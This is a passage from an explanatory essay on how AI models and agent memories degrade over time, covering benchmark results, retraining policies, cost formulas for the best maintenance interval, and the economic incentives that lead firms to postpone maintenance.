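U is the system's procedure for writing to memory, and θ (theta) is its settings, including the language model that does the writing. In the main tests, the program pauses at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. At each one, the agent answers questions from its memory without changing it, and the program compares the answers with a key. To measure maintenance losses, the researchers replace the memory-writing model at session 30 and compare the result with an otherwise identical run that keeps the original model.

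Zhu and colleagues did more than 400 runs across six settings (such as software planning and a personal assistant), ten memory systems and six language models.

### Finding the faulty step

To find out which part of the memory system caused a wrong answer, Zhu and colleagues repeat the question with parts of the system replaced by perfect ones. They first use a perfect retriever, which gives the agent every stored entry relevant to the question, including the misleading ones. Then they bypass the store as well and give the agent the relevant passages of the original conversation.

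Suppose an agent gets 60 per cent of answers right in normal use, 75 per cent with the perfect retriever and 98 per cent with the original conversation. Poor searching then accounts for 15 points of error and poor storage for 23. The last 2 points come from mistakes the agent makes even when it has the right information. Zhu and colleagues use such figures to identify the likely fault, not to divide the error exactly between causes.

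In one test case, a user mentioned a budgeting app that works with ZephyrBank and later asked about an acquaintance's app, which works with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's own app works with, six of the seven memory systems tested answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly when given a perfect retriever, so their owners would need to improve the search. Better search would not fix the other three, which had dropped ZephyrBank or lost its connection with the app and could answer correctly only from the original conversation.

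### What AgingBench found

The table shows losses for five of the memory systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote the memory and answered the questions. In the last column, the older GPT-4o mini took over the writing at session 30. The interference and maintenance figures are in percentage points.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history and searches it | 0% | 37 | 54% | 0 |
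| Extracts short entries and searches them (SimpleMem) | 0% | 11 | 9% | 0 |
| Keeps a notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18 |
| Rewrites one summary after each session | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24 |
| Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1 |

Agents whose systems keep every fact have trouble finding the right one and often give outdated values. Systems that rewrite their memories handle changes better but lose facts that never changed. The system in the last row nearly always had the latest version of a changed value, but by the end it had lost 97 per cent of the other facts. Results also varied a lot between runs. For the system with a single summary, maintenance loss averaged 24 points, with a standard deviation of 50.

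A better model helps only if it does the work that was going wrong. Given the full conversation, about 90,000 words, GPT-4o mini answered 8 per cent of factual questions correctly after 50 sessions, and GPT-6 Luna answered 94 per cent. When the agents had to search the history instead, the two models scored 58 and 62 per cent, because a better model can't use a passage the search didn't return.

Some combinations hardly deteriorated. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 kept the notebook, the agent lost 1 per cent of the facts, and its losses from interference and revision were 3 per cent and 4 per cent respectively. A firm using this agent would have had almost nothing to repair after 50 sessions.

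Even good models struggled with questions about the history of a value. In runs of 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna had to count the versions of a value with the full conversation in view. It was right 92 per cent of the time with six versions and 6 per cent with thirty. An office agent would need to count changes in this way to become suspicious of a supplier that keeps changing its bank details. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such counts separately and updating them as changes occur.

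AgingBench can't show how quickly an agent ages in weeks or months, because its conversations are synthetic and its 50-session runs contain as much competing material as its 200-session runs. The memory systems also followed their normal routines throughout, so the results show how different designs age, not what happens when a firm skips a planned clean-up. Experiments that add consolidation to an agent, or remove it, come closer to testing that.

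### What consolidation buys

Chauhan and colleagues tested a method loosely modelled on sleep. After every ten tasks, or when failures suddenly become more frequent, the agent groups its recent failures, turns each group into a short rule and deletes the original records. Rules fade unless later experience supports them. The agent extends a rule to a whole category of tasks once it holds in three contexts, and to all tasks once it holds in five.

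In a simulation based on 19,008 software problems, the share solved rose from 40.0 to 49.1 per cent. The gain was 5.4 points on the easiest problems and 13.2 on the hardest. The simulation was calibrated to the problems' difficulty, and its assumptions about how agents fail may account for part of the gain.

Tests on long conversations show the effect of skipped maintenance more directly. Without consolidation, accuracy fell from about 70 to about 58 per cent once a conversation had passed 100 turns. On a set of very long dialogues, consolidation raised accuracy by 7.6 points to 72.8 per cent, and the memory store levelled off near 472 entries instead of 675.

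How an agent spots outdated entries also matters. On questions about facts that change over time, using a language model to look for conflicts between entries raised consistency from 80.6 to 92.5 per cent. A cheaper version that looked for keywords lowered it slightly, to 79.5 per cent.

In *DreamBench-SWE*, Singh (2026) found no clear benefit from consolidation over a simple word-for-word record. Each test has an agent work on the same code in three sessions. The first two contain information it couldn't guess, such as a reviewer's rule that exports must carry an exact marker. The third gives it a task it should pass only if it remembers that information. Each memory system ran through 60 such sequences three times, for a total of 180 attempts.

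| What the agent kept | Tasks passed out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 |
| Plain summaries of each session | 21 |
| Consolidated notes, sorted by type | 80 |
| A word-for-word record of the key events | 89 |
| Both the consolidated notes and the word-for-word record | 95 |

In the main comparison, the two systems had 95 and 89 passes, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Singh points out that this doesn't prove they are equally good. In a second round with the same tasks, they had 83 and 82 passes.

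These tests are unlikely to show much benefit from pruning. Memory accumulates over only two sessions, and in an earlier version of the benchmark, 18 of the 22 tasks depended on recalling one statement exactly. Two groups of tasks were meant to test whether an agent can ignore misleading memories or hold back when it knows too little, but agents with no memory passed all of them, so these tasks measured nothing about memory. The results are compatible with those of Chauhan and colleagues if consolidation helps mainly in long histories, where clutter can build up. However, the two sets of experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a plausible explanation.

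### When maintenance does the damage

Repeated summarising can delete a fact that the model was told to keep. In one AgingBench run, the user mentioned a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4 and never again. The agent rewrote a single summary after each session, with instructions to preserve every named product. As the summary grew, the line about the brand drifted towards the end. After session 30 the summary kept exceeding its word limit, so the system cut off the end, and by session 35 the brand was gone.

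In another run, GPT-4o mini maintained the notebook. One update after session 24 deleted 86 notes and left five. The agent later named a college roommate's favourite brand as the user's own.

Replacing the model can do similar damage. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a memory from the older Haiku 4.5, the system that summarises everything but the latest session lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than it did without the change. A firm would ordinarily regard this as a routine upgrade. Upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-6 Luna instead helped the notebook system keep 21 points more of its facts. Systems that store separate entries and search them lost almost nothing in either case. A firm whose agent rewrites its own memory therefore has good reason to test whether the agent has kept its stored facts after an upgrade, as well as repeating its safety tests.

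Pruning can also remove the wrong entries. Chauhan and colleagues' method treats a memory as suspect if the agent used it in a task that failed. In the conversation where heavy pruning backfired, the questions were hard and the agent got many of them wrong anyway. After 21 rounds of consolidation, it finished 19.5 points below an agent that had kept everything. In Singh's experiments, the system had 80 passes with consolidated notes, 70 when it had to consolidate its entire store each time, and 88 when Singh switched off the step that repairs contradictions. Singh didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

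Maintaining predictive models also carries risks. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared update policies over nine years of data. Regular recalibration lowered the average calibration error but made it vary more from year to year than in a model that was never updated. Vela and colleagues note that an automatically retrained model may forget older patterns or settle on poor parameters, and that healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for such reasons. Some of the deferral in those industries may therefore be due to caution.

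### Which losses jump, and which ones users notice

Interference usually grows steadily, because each session adds a few more entries that resemble the right one. Ranking can also decline gradually. In the nine-year comparison of update policies, the untouched model's ranking began to worsen slowly after 2012. A firm can plan for losses like these, since last year's decline gives some idea of next year's.

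Sudden losses often follow an event, such as a change of model, a faulty clean-up or an abrupt change in the patients. But a system can also fail suddenly when a slow build-up passes a limit. In one AgingBench test, an agent searched a history for the current version of a value that the user kept changing. It was right 96 per cent of the time with 10 versions, 53 per cent with 20 and 32 per cent with 30. Accuracy fell sharply once there were more versions than a single search could return. A firm that checked the agent at 10 versions would have seen little sign of the problem.

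Users are much more likely to notice when an agent declines to answer or has plainly forgotten them than when it gives a plausible wrong answer. As the history they searched grew, agents in AgingBench increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else and rarely admitted that they didn't know. These questions asked for bare names and numbers, which discourages such admissions, so AgingBench also tested ordinary requests, such as writing an email to the user's nutritionist. Accuracy on these was even lower. Some drafts contained a placeholder where the name should be, which most people would spot, but others named the wrong person. Only a minority of the failed replies asked the user for the missing detail.

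Poor calibration is even harder to notice, because one patient's outcome can't show that a 20 per cent estimate was wrong, and researchers often don't check for it. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI models that predict infections and related complications after abdominal surgery. Only nine reported an explicit analysis of calibration. A hospital using one of the other models would have no published baseline for measuring later drift.

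## When does it pay to postpone maintenance?

Suppose a power company uses a model to spot overheating in its own turbines. If the model misses a fault, the company bears the whole cost of the damage and lost output. Such a company should still leave its model alone most of the time. How long it should wait depends on what a round of maintenance costs and how fast losses grow without one.

### The best interval

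Let K be the cost of one round of maintenance. For the power company, K is $40,000, which covers a drift audit, a recalibration and a repeat of the safety tests. Just after a round, the model misses only the faults it would miss however well it was maintained. Then the turbines age, engineers swap sensors, and the model starts to miss more. Let a be the amount by which the monthly loss from these additional misses grows each month. If a is $5,000, the company is losing $5,000 a month after one month and $10,000 a month after two.

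If the company waits T months between rounds, its monthly loss climbs in a straight line from zero to aT, so the average is aT/2. The cost of the round, spread over the same period, is K/T a month. Together:

average monthly cost = K/T + aT/2

A longer wait lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where a slightly longer wait saves exactly as much on maintenance as it adds in losses, which is where K/T² = a/2. Solving for T gives

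T = √(2K/a)

For the power company, 2K/a is 80,000 divided by 5,000, or 16, so the best interval is four months.

| Months between rounds | Maintenance per month | Average loss per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $2,500 | $42,500 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| 12 | $3,333 | $30,000 | $33,333 |

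A production engineer derived a formula of the same form in 1913 for how much stock a factory should order at once. Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than the costs do. If automation cut K to a quarter, the best interval would only halve. Waiting twice or half as long as the best interval raises the total cost by only 25 per cent.

The company can also apply the rule without a calendar, by keeping a running total of losses since the last round and doing the maintenance when the total reaches K, the cost of a round. This works because the losses over the best interval add up to aT²/2, which is $40,000, the same as K.

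All this assumes that losses grow steadily, but many of the models and agents described earlier declined unevenly. If an event such as a faulty update raises the monthly loss by $10,000 and the loss then stays constant, there is no optimal interval between repairs. The company should repair the model immediately if it will keep using the model for more than four months, and otherwise not at all.

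### When the system will soon be replaced

Let L be the number of months until the company replaces the system. If it never does any maintenance, it loses aL²/2 in total. A single round does most good at mid-life, because it splits the period into two equal halves, each with a loss of a(L/2)²/2. The two halves add up to aL²/4, so the round saves aL²/4 and costs K. It pays only if

L > 2√(K/a)

In the example, maintenance pays only if the system stays in use for more than about 5.7 months. Over five months, the company's total cost is $62,500 with no maintenance and $71,250 with one round. Over twelve months, the best plan is two rounds, in months four and eight.

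Even when a round of maintenance is due, it may not be worth doing. Four months after the last round, another would lower the monthly loss by $20,000 for as long as the company keeps the model, so it would pay for itself in two months. If the company plans to switch the model off in six weeks, it should skip the round.

Operations researchers long ago studied the same problem for machines. *Optimal Maintenance Policy and Sale Date of a Machine* treats upkeep and the sale date as a single decision, in which the owner weighs the machine's output and its resale price. *Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure* adds a risk of breakdown that rises with age, and finds that the optimal level of upkeep never increases while the owner has the machine. The resale price gives the owner some reason to maintain the machine until it is sold. A retired AI model usually has no resale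 price, so its owner has even less reason to maintain it in its last months.

Fast turnover can therefore make it sensible to skip maintenance. If a supplier delivers a better model every five months, the power company may be right not to maintain any of them. But somebody has to calibrate and test each new model on the company's own turbines. Otherwise, the company may replace a model that has drifted with one that fits its turbines poorly from the start.

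The argument also fails for components that are kept when the model is replaced. When a company gives its office agent a new language model, it usually keeps the agent's stored notes, prompts and connections to the payment software. For these components, L is their own lifetime, which may be many times that of the model.

Suppose the agent's notes last three years, with the same K and a as before. If the company never cleans them up, it loses $3.24 million. If it cleans them up every four months, it spends $320,000 on eight rounds and loses $360,000, for a total of $680,000. In practice, losses are unlikely to grow evenly for three years, but a manager who assumes that each new model resets them will make a large mistake. The AgingBench experiments found that a new model can even damage the notes it takes over.

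### Paying later and waiting to learn

Money spent later costs a firm less than money spent now, because the firm can use it in the meantime. At an interest rate of 1 per cent a month, postponing a $40,000 round by a month saves $400. This is very little compared with losses that have already reached $20,000 a month. If the power company discounts all its future costs at a monthly rate r, its best interval solves

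rT − 1 + e^(−rT) = r²K/a

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a month, T rises from 4 months to 4.03, a delay of less than a day. At 5 per cent a month, or about 80 per cent a year, it rises by about four days. Ordinary discounting therefore can't justify a long delay when losses build up within months. It matters much more for distant harm. At 1 per cent a month, a loss of $100,000 ten years from now counts as about $30,000 today. A start-up that may run out of cash before its next funding round could also have good reason to postpone almost any maintenance.

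A better reason to wait is that the firm may learn something. Suppose a heatwave makes the turbine model miss more faults, at a cost of $10,000 a month. The problem is equally likely to end within a month or to last for the remaining year of the model's life. Retraining the model now costs $40,000, while never retraining it has an expected cost of $65,000. If the firm waits a month and retrains only if the problem persists, it expects to pay $10,000 plus half of $40,000, or $30,000. Economists call the $10,000 it saves by waiting rather than retraining now an option value.

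Waiting is worth less when the monthly loss is higher. Above $20,000 a month, the company should retrain immediately, even with the same uncertainty. Waiting would have been the better choice for some real models, such as the suicide-attempt score whose early error faded without repair.

This argument justifies postponing a repair, but not the audit that would show whether the repair is needed. Many failures of AI systems are silent, so a company that stops collecting data on outcomes learns nothing by waiting, and the chance to learn more is the main reason to postpone other work.

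### When the loss is a rare accident

Maintenance sometimes prevents an unlikely disaster instead of a steady loss. Suppose a missed fault can destroy a turbine at a cost of $5 million, and the monthly chance of this rises by 0.1 percentage points each month after the last round of maintenance. The expected monthly loss then grows by $5,000 each month (0.1 per cent of $5 million), and the best interval is again about four months. But a manager who did no maintenance at all would still have about a 93 per cent chance of seeing no accident in the first year.

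The calculation also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 million as no worse than a certain loss of $50,000. A company should give the accident more weight if it could be ruined by it. If the company counts the accident as twice as bad as the dollar loss, *a* doubles and the best interval falls to 2.8 months. Senju (1957) made a similar point about machine parts in *A Probabilistic Approach to Preventive Maintenance*. If a breakdown could do grave damage, it seems unwise to use a part for its whole natural life, even though replacing parts early means throwing away some that still work.

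How the risk of failure changes over time also matters. Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, looked for the schedules that keep equipment running for the largest share of the time, and found that they depend on how its failures are distributed. If an old part is no more likely to fail next month than a new one, replacing it early achieves nothing.

An AI system with a constant risk still needs checks, because an audit finds faults that are already there. Suppose a new hidden fault appears with a 10 per cent chance each month, however old the system is, and costs $50,000 a month until someone finds it. The expected number of undiscovered faults rises between audits, so the company's expected monthly loss grows each month by 10 per cent of $50,000. This is $5,000, as before, so the company should audit every four months.

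### Rules that take the cost of retraining into account

In practice a firm doesn't know a in advance, and losses rarely grow at a constant rate. Computer scientists have therefore looked for rules that use recent data to decide when to retrain a model. Most of this research concerns accuracy and the cost of retraining. Retraining is only one part of safety maintenance, but the other parts involve the same kind of choice between acting and waiting.

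Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, compare the cost of retraining a model with what they call staleness cost. They estimate staleness cost by counting the model's errors on new data that resemble the questions people currently ask it, then subtracting the errors it made on similar data when it was trained. If studio flats have changed in price but an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, the staleness cost is low and the agent can keep the old model. The user has to express the cost of retraining in errors too, for example by deciding that five seconds of computing are worth 150 wrong answers.

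They tested three rules for using these costs to decide when to retrain. The first retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, the second when the accumulated staleness cost passes one, and the third at a fixed interval. They tuned each rule on 25 batches of past data, then compared its total cost on later batches with the lowest cost possible in hindsight. The table shows the average excess across a range of retraining costs.

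| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on current staleness | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Threshold on accumulated staleness | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| Tuned calendar | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| Standard drift detector (ADWIN) | 286% | 86% | 74% |

Never retraining was much cheaper for electricity prices than retraining on a tuned schedule or whenever a detector found drift, but it cost more than twice the optimum for flight delays. The detector did badly on all three datasets, partly because it ignores the cost of retraining.

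Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, derive a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile:

number of retrains ≤ H − √(α/G)

H is the number of periods left. α is the cost of retraining, as a multiple of the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. G is the most that one more period of data can change the error rate. If retraining costs as much as getting half a period's predictions wrong, and each period's data changes the error rate by at most one percentage point, the square root of α/G is about 7.1. With eight periods left, the limit is below one, so the firm shouldn't retrain at all. The condition resembles the one for planned replacement, where the square root of K/a also sets the minimum life.

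Regol and colleagues calculated the best retraining schedule for the electricity data, assuming perfect knowledge of future data. When retraining was cheap, the best schedule included 5.6 retrainings on average and gave 83 per cent accuracy. When retraining cost nine times as much, it was best never to retrain, even though accuracy was only 66 per cent. Keeping a visibly outdated model can therefore be the right choice for its owner, provided that the owner has estimated the cost of errors correctly.

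### Learning debt

Two papers from 2026 bring this research closer to the idea of technical debt. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) compares the deployed model, which stays frozen between retrains, with a hypothetical one that learns from every observation as it arrives. Katz calls the gap between the two "learning debt".

Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, measures this gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A second, "shadow" model keeps learning in the background. The debt is the divergence between what the shadow model and the deployed model have each inferred about the quantities they estimate. A related measure compares their forecasts. If the hospital's frozen model gives a patient a 20 per cent risk and the shadow model gives one in three,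 the divergence is

⅓ × ln(0.333/0.2) + ⅔ × ln(0.667/0.8) ≈ 0.05

If the two forecasts agreed, it would be zero.

Katz derives a threshold from the costs of two mistakes, retraining when nothing has changed and waiting when something has. In the first paper, a firm should retrain when the probability of a real change exceeds the cost of retraining divided by the cost of staying out of date. If retraining costs $1,000 and an outdated model would cost $1,500 before the next opportunity to act, the threshold is two-thirds. In the second paper, the threshold is the cost of needless retraining divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of waiting. The two formulas agree if the extra cost of waiting is the cost of staying out of date minus the cost of retraining. In this example the difference is $500, and 1,000/(1,000 + 500) is again two-thirds.

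In a more general version, the firm retrains when the loss it expects over the next period exceeds the cost of retraining. A firm following this rule can wait too long, because retraining also prevents losses in later periods. The power company would wait until its monthly loss reached $40,000, in about the eighth month, and pay 25 per cent more than necessary. Katz acknowledges that counting later periods could change the threshold. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested a similar one-period rule. It did well on their three real datasets, but on artificial data with gradual drift it cost 185 per cent more than the optimum, compared with 46 per cent more for their tuned threshold.

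Katz tested learning debt in simulations with 72 combinations of drift and retraining cost. The most successful policy retrained when the debt, adjusted for the model's age, passed a tuned threshold. Without the adjustment, debt would grow even in a stable world because the shadow model keeps learning. This policy cost less than retraining on a tuned calendar schedule in all 72 cases, by about a third on average. It beat CUSUM, an older method that keeps a running total of how far the deployed model has fallen behind, by only 2.5 per cent. When Katz made retraining very cheap, the policy beat the calendar schedule in only 48 cases and lost to CUSUM in most.

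Katz, who works at Airbnb, also describes two years of the company's booking forecasts. After a change in payment policy in January 2024, customers booked closer to their stay. The debt rule called for retraining on 8 March, 16 weeks before the next scheduled date. By Katz's accounting, the six-monthly schedule cost 9.33 units and the debt rule 3.33. This was one event at one company, and Airbnb can't release the data. The simulations used a simple model whose debt can be calculated exactly, which is not possible for most deployed systems.

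### Calendars, triggers and doing nothing

Other experiments favour retraining on a fixed schedule. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, allowed several policies the same number of retrains (5, 10 or 20) and measured accuracy after a change in the data. Among models that stayed frozen between retrains, a fixed schedule beat two kinds of automatic trigger by 8.6 to 16 percentage points on artificial data when the drift was abrupt or gradual. One trigger reacted to rising errors and used most of its retrains on random noise before the real change. The other, a statistical detector, often missed gradual drift and left most of its retrains unused.

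Dasari and Katz disagree partly because they treat the cost of retraining differently. In Dasari's experiments, a policy gained nothing by using fewer retrains than it was allowed, whereas Katz counted a cost for each one. Dasari's triggers also ignored costs. In a second set of tests, the model learned a little from every new observation, and no schedule was meaningfully better than never retraining. Those tests used a simple model that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, whereas a hospital may wait weeks for its answers.

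*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) expresses the cost of a retrain as the number of wrong predictions that would cost the same. When a retrain cost no more than one error, retraining constantly or after every drift alarm usually did best. The exception was a stream of poker hands with no documented drift, on which constant retraining led to 379 useless retrains. As retraining became more expensive, doing nothing became more attractive. On four of the 13 data streams, it beat both of these policies and the paper's own more cautious method once a retrain cost more than about 960 to 1,980 errors, depending on the stream. A $40,000 retrain is equivalent to 2,000 errors if each error costs $20, which is above all four thresholds, but to only 20 errors if each costs $2,000.

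Updating a model less often can save a lot at a modest loss of accuracy. In the nine-year comparison in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, a policy that responded to drift retrained once and recalibrated twice. It cost about 73 per cent less than regular retraining and had an AUC of 0.641, compared with 0.661 for regular retraining. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025) reports that its system put off retraining during minor shifts without a significant loss of performance. Neither result shows that the saving was worth the extra errors, because that depends on what the errors do to people.

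The costs in these experiments can also make a safety check look wasteful. Sadeghian and colleagues' method tests each retrained model on a small share of cases before releasing it fully. When retraining was cheap, removing this test improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. But their calculation weighted every error equally, and a hospital would want the test mainly to catch the few errors that could kill someone.

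### What would prove skimping

A firm that is late to audit a model isn't necessarily skimping on maintenance. The model may have barely drifted, or the firm may plan to replace it soon or be waiting to see whether a change lasts.

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied when Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, replaced bus engines. A new engine costs a fixed sum now, while an old one costs more to keep running. Shum explains in *Lecture notes*, on Rust's paper, that the manager should keep the old engine until it reaches a cutoff mileage. A worn engine therefore doesn't show that the manager is careless. Rust compared Zurcher's decisions with a model of the best ones and tested whether he was myopic, meaning that he ignored future costs. *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?* repeated the six main tests after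 resolving discrepancies in the data and found almost the same statistical results.

A similar test for an AI system would require the cost of a round of maintenance, the planned replacement date, and what the firm knew when it decided to wait. It would also require an estimate of how fast the losses were growing, including those of people outside the firm. An investigator who lacks that last figure can still work out what it would have to be to justify the delay. For a system with no replacement date in sight, turning the interval formula round gives

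a = 2K/T²

If a round of maintenance costs $40,000 and a firm does one every twelve months, its schedule is right only if the monthly loss grows by about $556 each month. If the loss grows much faster, say by $5,000 each month, the firm is waiting too long, and its schedule costs everyone affected a combined $13,333 a month more than necessary.

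## Why might a firm postpone maintenance longer than is best for everyone?

Few organisations are like the power company in the earlier example, which bore all of its own losses, knew how fast they were growing and had staff free to do the work. If other people bear part of the loss, a firm will wait too long even if its managers calculate perfectly. A firm may also wait too long because nobody gets credit for prevention, profits look weak this quarter, its engineers are busy with breakdowns, or it expects another company to do the work. Researchers have studied most of these problems in mines, airlines, factories and power stations, and some of their findings are reassuring.

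### When others bear the loss

Suppose a turbine fault also cuts off electricity to nearby factories, which receive no compensation, so the power company bears only a quarter of the total loss. Let s be the firm's share. Its own average monthly cost is then K/T + saT/2, and the interval that minimises this cost is

T = √(2K/(sa))

With K at $40,000, a at $5,000 and s at 1/4, the company waits eight months between rounds instead of four. Its own cost falls from $12,500 to $10,000 a month, while the factories' losses rise from $7,500 to $15,000. Without anyone at the company making a mistake, the total rises from $20,000 to $25,000 a month.

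| Firm's share of the loss | Interval the firm chooses | Total monthly cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 months | $20,000 |
| 1/4 | 8 months | $25,000 |
| 1/16 | 16 months | $42,500 |
| 1/100 | 40 months | $101,000 |

The amount of maintenance a firm does rises with the square root of the harm it takes into account, so a firm that ignores three-quarters of the harm still does half as much maintenance as it should. The hospital that bore €3,000 of every €30,000 in harm would wait about three times as long as is best for everyone, and the total cost would be about 74 per cent higher than necessary.

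This is less reassuring for a system with a short life. If the power company plans to replace its model after ten months, one round of maintenance at mid-life would cut the total cost to everyone from $250,000 to $165,000. But the company's own losses would fall by only $31,250, less than the $40,000 the maintenance would cost it, so it does none. The square root also no longer applies when an event permanently raises the monthly loss. A repair that is worth making for everyone combined if the model has more than four months left is worth making for the company only if the model has more than sixteen months left.

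The problem is worse for rare catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a failure would do $500 million of damage, and its monthly chance rises by 0.001 percentage points each month after a round of maintenance. The expected loss again grows by $5,000 a month. If the company is worth $5 million, it bears only a hundredth of that loss, as in the bottom row of the table, even if a court holds it liable for everything. It would wait 40 months between rounds. The monthly chance of failure would still be only 0.04 per cent by then, so the company would probably never learn that it had waited too long.

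A firm that could not pay for all the damage it might cause has less reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examines this problem in Texas oil and gas drilling, where a 2001 law made firms insure themselves against damage they could not pay for. Insurers considered a driller's finances and safety history when setting its premium, according to the American Economic Association's account of the study. A careless driller therefore began paying for the risk before any accident. The environmental record of small firms improved substantially. They also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, so some of the overall benefit may have come from this shift.

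Ramseyer (2011) applies the same reasoning to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. He argues that Tokyo Electric built its reactors as it did because limited liability meant it would never pay the full cost of a meltdown. He also argues that the disaster was not improbable, since huge earthquakes and tsunamis strike that coast every century. His argument concerns one company's motives, and construction more than upkeep. Boomhower's evidence is stronger because it shows that firms responded when the law changed who would pay.

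A firm can lose money when it harms others. Workers may demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. An airline that has an accident can face repairs, damage claims, higher insurance premiums and fewer passengers, as Rose (1990) notes in *Profitability and Product Quality*. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that each one-standard-deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1 per cent lower company value. They can't rule out other explanations for that link, but it suggests that s is often larger than the legal position alone would imply.

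The share of the harm that the firm itself bears, s, probably varies a great deal among AI systems. If an AI office agent pays the wrong supplier, the company using it loses the money, notices, and complains to the developer. A hospital patient whose risk score was too low doesn't know that a model should have alerted a nurse, and so can't sue, complain or choose another hospital.

### Nobody gets credit for prevention

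Suppose an engineer at a software vendor can either build features or audit a model used by a hospital. An hour on features is worth $100, and an hour of auditing prevents $150 of harm. On a fixed salary, the engineer works 40 hours a week, 30 on features and 10 on audits as the manager asked, and produces $4,500 of value. Then the vendor introduces a bonus for each feature. The engineer now works 44 hours, all on features, and produces $4,400. The manager sees feature output rise by almost half but has no figure for the harm the missing audits would have prevented.

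Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. If a worker has two tasks and finds an hour on either equally tiring, the worker will divide time between them only when an extra hour earns the same on both. If nobody can measure the results of an audit, the firm can't pay for those results, so any bonus for features will pull the worker away from auditing. This helps explain why firms often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and workers would respond strongly to a bonus. A firm can also separate the jobs, so that one engineer builds features for a bonus and another audits models for a salary.

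*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) reports, from more than a dozen case studies, that most organisations rewarded people who rescued troubled projects over people who prevented the trouble. The title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company, and one project leader said that rescuing projects was how he had been promoted. At another firm, engineers were supposed to put their designs and test results in a shared library for others to reuse. Many didn't, because writing them up slowed their own projects and the benefit went to somebody else's. These interviews show what firms reward, but not how much prevention they lose as a result.

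A firm may also postpone maintenance because its customers can't observe it. A hospital that can't tell a well-maintained model from a neglected one has no reason to pay more for the first, so the vendor can't recover the cost of upkeep through its price. Rose makes this point about airlines that know more about their own safety than passengers, employees or insurers do, though she adds that in theory such an airline could spend too much on safety as well as too little. Savage, in a chapter on airline economics, observes that safety is arguably the most important quality of a flight, but airlines rarely compete on it openly. He attributes this to market failures, which leave little difference in safety between mainstream carriers.

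Safety can be high even when differences in it are small. The large US airlines in Rose's data had about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s. Federal inspectors deserve part of the credit, but concern for its reputation can also lead an airline to operate safely, because accidents that kill people or wreck an aircraft are hard to conceal.

Reputation is a weaker check on AI systems that fail silently. A vendor's reputation suffers only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the model, and can tell that poor maintenance caused it. AI developers do have one advantage over airlines, because software can record every prediction. Where outcomes are available, a vendor could publish calibration figures every month at little extra cost. Customers could use the figures to compare vendors, and managers could reward teams for good results. But publishing them would also encourage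 teams to focus on those figures and neglect whatever they omit, such as errors in a small group of patients.

### Earnings targets and tight budgets

A manager can improve the profits reported for the quarter ending on 31 March by moving a $40,000 audit into April. The accounts show the saving immediately but may never show the extra harm from the delay.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 financial executives what their company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss an earnings target. In the main sample of 304 answers, 79.9 per cent agreed that it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 11.2 per cent disagreed. Agreement was higher at technology companies (90.0 per cent) than at others (78.8 per cent). Just over 55 per cent said their company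 would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value, but only 7.9 per cent said it would change an accounting assumption. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," and the executives seemed to worry more about their careers than their bonuses.

The survey question was hypothetical, and it grouped maintenance with advertising, so an executive who would cut only advertising would also have agreed. But a summary from the researchers' university, Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, lists deferred maintenance separately among the measures companies reported using. Only about a tenth of the executives approached took part. Stock market pressure can't be the whole explanation, because 86.4 per cent of the small group from private companies said they would cut spending too.

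A short delay does little damage. If the power company in the original example, which bears all its losses, lengthens the interval between audits from four months to five, its total monthly cost rises from $20,000 to $20,500. The danger is that the company may postpone the audit again, because the next quarter also has a target.

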